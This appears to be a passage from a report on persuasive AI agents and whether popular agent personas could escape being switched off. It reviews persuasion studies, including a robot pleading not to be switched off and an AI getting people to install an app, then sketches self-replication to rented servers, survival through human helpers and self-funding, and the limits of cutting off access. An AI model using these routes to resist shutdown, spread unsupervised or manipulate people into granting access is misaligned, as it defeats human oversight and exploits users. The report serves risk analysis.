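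The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length, it made 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little sense of when a partner said something false.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

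### From opinions to money and access

People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so a changed opinion may be a poor guide to whether they would pay for an agent or give it access to their accounts. Several experiments have asked people to do more than give an opinion.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Facts did the most to change people's opinions, but of the eight approaches compared, the one built on facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. So an agent would probably find it easier to get money from people already fond of it than to win over sceptics.

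Hackenburg and Wagner's team also ran an experiment on donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. The AI raised about three times as much as the canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot instructed to promote certain titles. The chatbot strongly affected which book people chose, and labelling the promoted books as sponsored made little difference. But the chatbot didn't make people more likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead. It may be easier to steer a choice someone is already making, such as which agent to install, than to get them to want an agent at all.

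The closest test of whether an AI can persuade people to give it access comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams. Twenty-two people chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, and believed both were human. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people agreed when the AI asked, and four when the human did. The partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. An agent that people know is an AI might also do worse.

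The closest evidence on how people respond to an agent's plea to be kept running comes from an experiment with a small robot. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), students spent ten minutes with the robot and were then told they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared. Some who left it on felt sorry for it, while others thought they should respect its wishes or feared doing something wrong.

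| What people were asked to do | Result with AI or the robot's plea | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 12.8 points more signed in one study and 19.7 in another | A neutral chat |
| Give part of a £1 bonus to charity | 21p more than after a neutral chat | 7p more with professional canvassers |
| Choose a book, some of them sponsored | 61% chose a sponsored one | 22% with a search engine |
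| Install an app after a week of chat | 46% agreed | 18% for a human partner |
| Switch off a robot if they liked | 30% left it on | 2% when it said nothing |

These effects are large, but most of the requests were easy to grant. The donors were giving away money they had just received, and people lost nothing by leaving the robot on. Even so, 70% of those who heard its plea tried to switch it off. It made no significant difference to that decision whether the robot had been friendly or businesslike. The evidence on likeability is mixed, however. *It was Tragic* (2025), a later study of a robot's shutdown, cites other work in which people hesitated more before switching off an intelligent and agreeable robot.

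None of these AI models asked for money to pay for its own computing. People might give less to cover a machine's running costs than to help children in need. Even at 21p per conversation, Sami would need more than 100 conversations a day to cover its running costs of $30 a day, each with someone willing to talk for about ten minutes. The experiments paid participants for their time, but most people who receive an agent's email never reply.

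Persuasion fades, but how much that matters depends on what the agent gets. Someone making a monthly payment can reconsider it every month, and the donation experiment found no detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later. But a permission can remain in place for years after the user loses enthusiasm, so a single persuasive conversation may be enough.

### How much more appealing agents could become

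Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, raising an effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing. Size alone is therefore unlikely to produce an irresistible persuader soon.

Training a model specifically to persuade is much cheaper. The researchers built a reward model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), reinforcement learning also made small models considerably more persuasive. Anyone who can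 train a small model could use such methods, including a company that wants to keep its subscribers.

The gains were much smaller for the leading models, at 0.6 points on average. These models had already been trained extensively, and their possible replies may have differed too little for the reward model to pick a much better one. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, how fast people read also limits it. Friendliness had a similar limit in the Oxford trial of warm chatbots, where the warmest version put people off.

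In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested a model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. The results also differed between countries and between public policy, finance and health, so an agent that is very good at raising money from American investors might fail to persuade Indian patients.

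Appeal can therefore increase, and companies can increase it faster than blind selection among personas can. The experiments don't show that it can increase without limit. They also test one persuader at a time, whereas outside the laboratory an agent competes with other agents, advertisers, friends and whatever else people want to do.

### An agent that fits in a few small files

A popular agent like OpenClaw seems more likely than a popular model to reach the point where nobody can switch it off, because its files are much smaller. An OpenClaw agent's persona files take up about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a large model, some 500 billion numbers, take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the agent's files would upload in a fraction of a second and the weights in about nine days.

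Such an agent could therefore copy itself to a rented server, install the public program there and pay for access to a model. This has been called personality self-replication. An operator might ask for the first copy, and the danger begins when nobody supervises the copies. Selection could then favour the versions that spread best.

The likely harms resemble those of computer viruses: fraud, spam and stolen computing power. Viruses can be hard to eradicate. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers used by a criminal program called Emotet and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. Still, viruses haven't threatened civilisation, and an agent that only rents its model is easier to stop than a virus in one respect, because the company that runs the model can refuse to serve it.

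### What a willing person would add

Personality self-replication in its pure form needs no human helper, but the cases in this report suggest that many agents would have one. A helper removes most of the practical obstacles by ordinary means.

| What the agent needs | Without a helper | With a willing person | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account | Identity checks may keep it out | The person opens one in their own name | The service, or the person |
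| Money | It has to earn it or find a free service | The person pays a monthly bill | The person, or their bank |
| Hardware | It rents a server | The person gives it a computer at home | The person, or a court |
| Political defence | It can post, but has no vote | Customers and voters object to its removal | Companies and legislators, if they accept the protest |

An agent with helpers would also be harder to distinguish from the many legitimate agents that people run at home. But a named person who pays the bills is easier to find than an unsupervised program. That person can also change their mind about running the agent, and the law can hold them responsible.

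A persona's survival depends more on how many helpers it has than on how devoted any one of them is. Suppose each helper has a 10% chance of giving up in any month. A persona with one helper has a 72% chance of losing that helper within a year. With ten independent helpers, the chance of losing all of them in a year is under 4%. With 100, it is practically zero, and about 28 would still be active. Even after three years without new recruits, the chance that all 100 have gone is only about 10%.

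The people who run these agents influence one another, so a scandal or a new fashion could make many of them quit at once. The spiral communities shrank in this way after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Some copies could still outlast the craze, because a few dozen people are enough to keep a persona going, though not enough to make it powerful.

### Who pays when the novelty has gone

Computing costs money every day, which ought to limit the number of agents that nobody needs. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post, gives about a 35% chance that, within a few years, an open-source agent will get past this limit by earning enough to cover its own costs and make a modest profit. In the post's scenario, people would then have a reason to launch huge numbers of these agents, and governments or criminals could use agents that paid for their own attacks.

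Commenters on the post answered that the profits would soon disappear. If everyone runs such agents, they compete for the same odd jobs and the price of the work falls. Large companies also buy computing and electricity more cheaply, so they could start another worker for less than a lone agent must earn to keep running. One commenter thought fraud would be an exception, because honest businesses would not use up those opportunities.

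The economic objection is strong against agents that have to fund themselves, and the earnings of self-funding agents so far support it. It is weaker against an agent that people like. Someone who pays $20 a month for a companion isn't looking for a profit and may pay even if the agent does no useful work, so cheaper competitors won't necessarily drive it out.

Running a model on a private machine is also affordable, at least for an enthusiast. A computer that draws 500 watts all day uses 12 kilowatt-hours, which at 20 cents each costs $2.40 a day, or about $72 a month, plus the price of the machine. Many hobbies cost more. But every copy adds another monthly bill, so an agent that depends on such people can't multiply as cheaply as a computer virus, which uses its victims' electricity.

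### Cutting off access

Model providers are the most obvious place to stop a harmful agent that runs on rented models. A handful of companies serve the strongest models, and they can close accounts, refuse certain requests or change the model for everyone. Hosting companies can shut down a server, and banks can block a card. But none of them can act against an agent they haven't noticed, and an agent that pays its bills and does nothing conspicuous looks like any other customer.

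Open-weight models weaken this control, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A person who runs one at home needs no model provider or hosting company. Open models have generally been worse than the best closed ones at long tasks, which gives providers some power over the most capable agents. For any given ability, that power lasts only until an open model catches up, because no provider can then take the ability away.

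Even then, the owner of a machine can switch it off, and a court can order them to. But it is no longer possible to stop every copy at once. If 10,000 people run a persona at home, ending it means persuading or forcing all of them to shut it down, which some may regard as killing a friend. A government might manage that if the agent were plainly dangerous, but it would take a long time, and many voters would object if the danger were uncertain.

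### Whether helpful agents would win

Users have good reasons to prefer an agent that does its job to one that exploits them. Clingy replies from companion apps made people want to quit, and begging emails mostly annoyed their recipients. If people can easily compare agents and switch between them, competition should remove many of the bad ones without help from a regulator.

This works only for harm that users can see. Users may prefer a sycophantic model that endorses their mistakes to one that corrects them. Switching also gets harder as an agent accumulates notes and permissions and its user grows fond of it. And an agent may serve its operator well while harming everyone else, for example by writing spam, in which case the operator has little reason to replace it.

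Competition also can't separate agents that are helpful because they have good aims from agents that are helpful only for now. Both would receive more permissions as they proved themselves. An exploitative agent that begs and sulks is therefore less worrying than a reliable one whose aims have never been tested in a situation where it would lose something by helping. Researchers could not tell the two kinds of helpful agent apart in any experiment where people rate their conversations.

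### What harmful aims would add

Being likeable does not in itself make an agent harmful, and the most popular persona might be kind and honest. A catastrophe would therefore require a separate source of harm, and the most ordinary one is a person who controls the agent. An operator can tell a popular agent to commit fraud, and whoever controls the company behind it can change the behavior of millions of copies with one update.

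A flaw in the underlying model could have the same reach, because agents with different names and characters may all run on one model and would share any harmful tendency it had. The agents' popularity would not have caused the tendency, but it would have given the model access to millions of mailboxes and bank accounts before anyone found out. People could also lose influence without any system having a harmful aim, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, simply by handing over one task after another to systems that did the work better.

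How much damage the agents could do depends on what they control. Ten thousand enthusiasts with 500-watt machines would have about 5 megawatts of computing, far less than a single large AI data centre. Agents running on those machines could cause a great deal of trouble, but they wouldn't have the resources to take over a country. They could gain much more through the products of a few companies, but those companies can still withdraw the products.

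A catastrophe of this kind would require gains that are both large and hard to reverse. So far, only the small gains have been hard to reverse. Better open-weight models could change that by making each private machine more powerful, and so could laws that gave AI systems a right to continue running. Dependence is probably the more likely route. If hospitals, banks and government offices relied on one well-liked agent, its maker could still switch it off, but doing so could cause so much immediate harm that nobody would dare.
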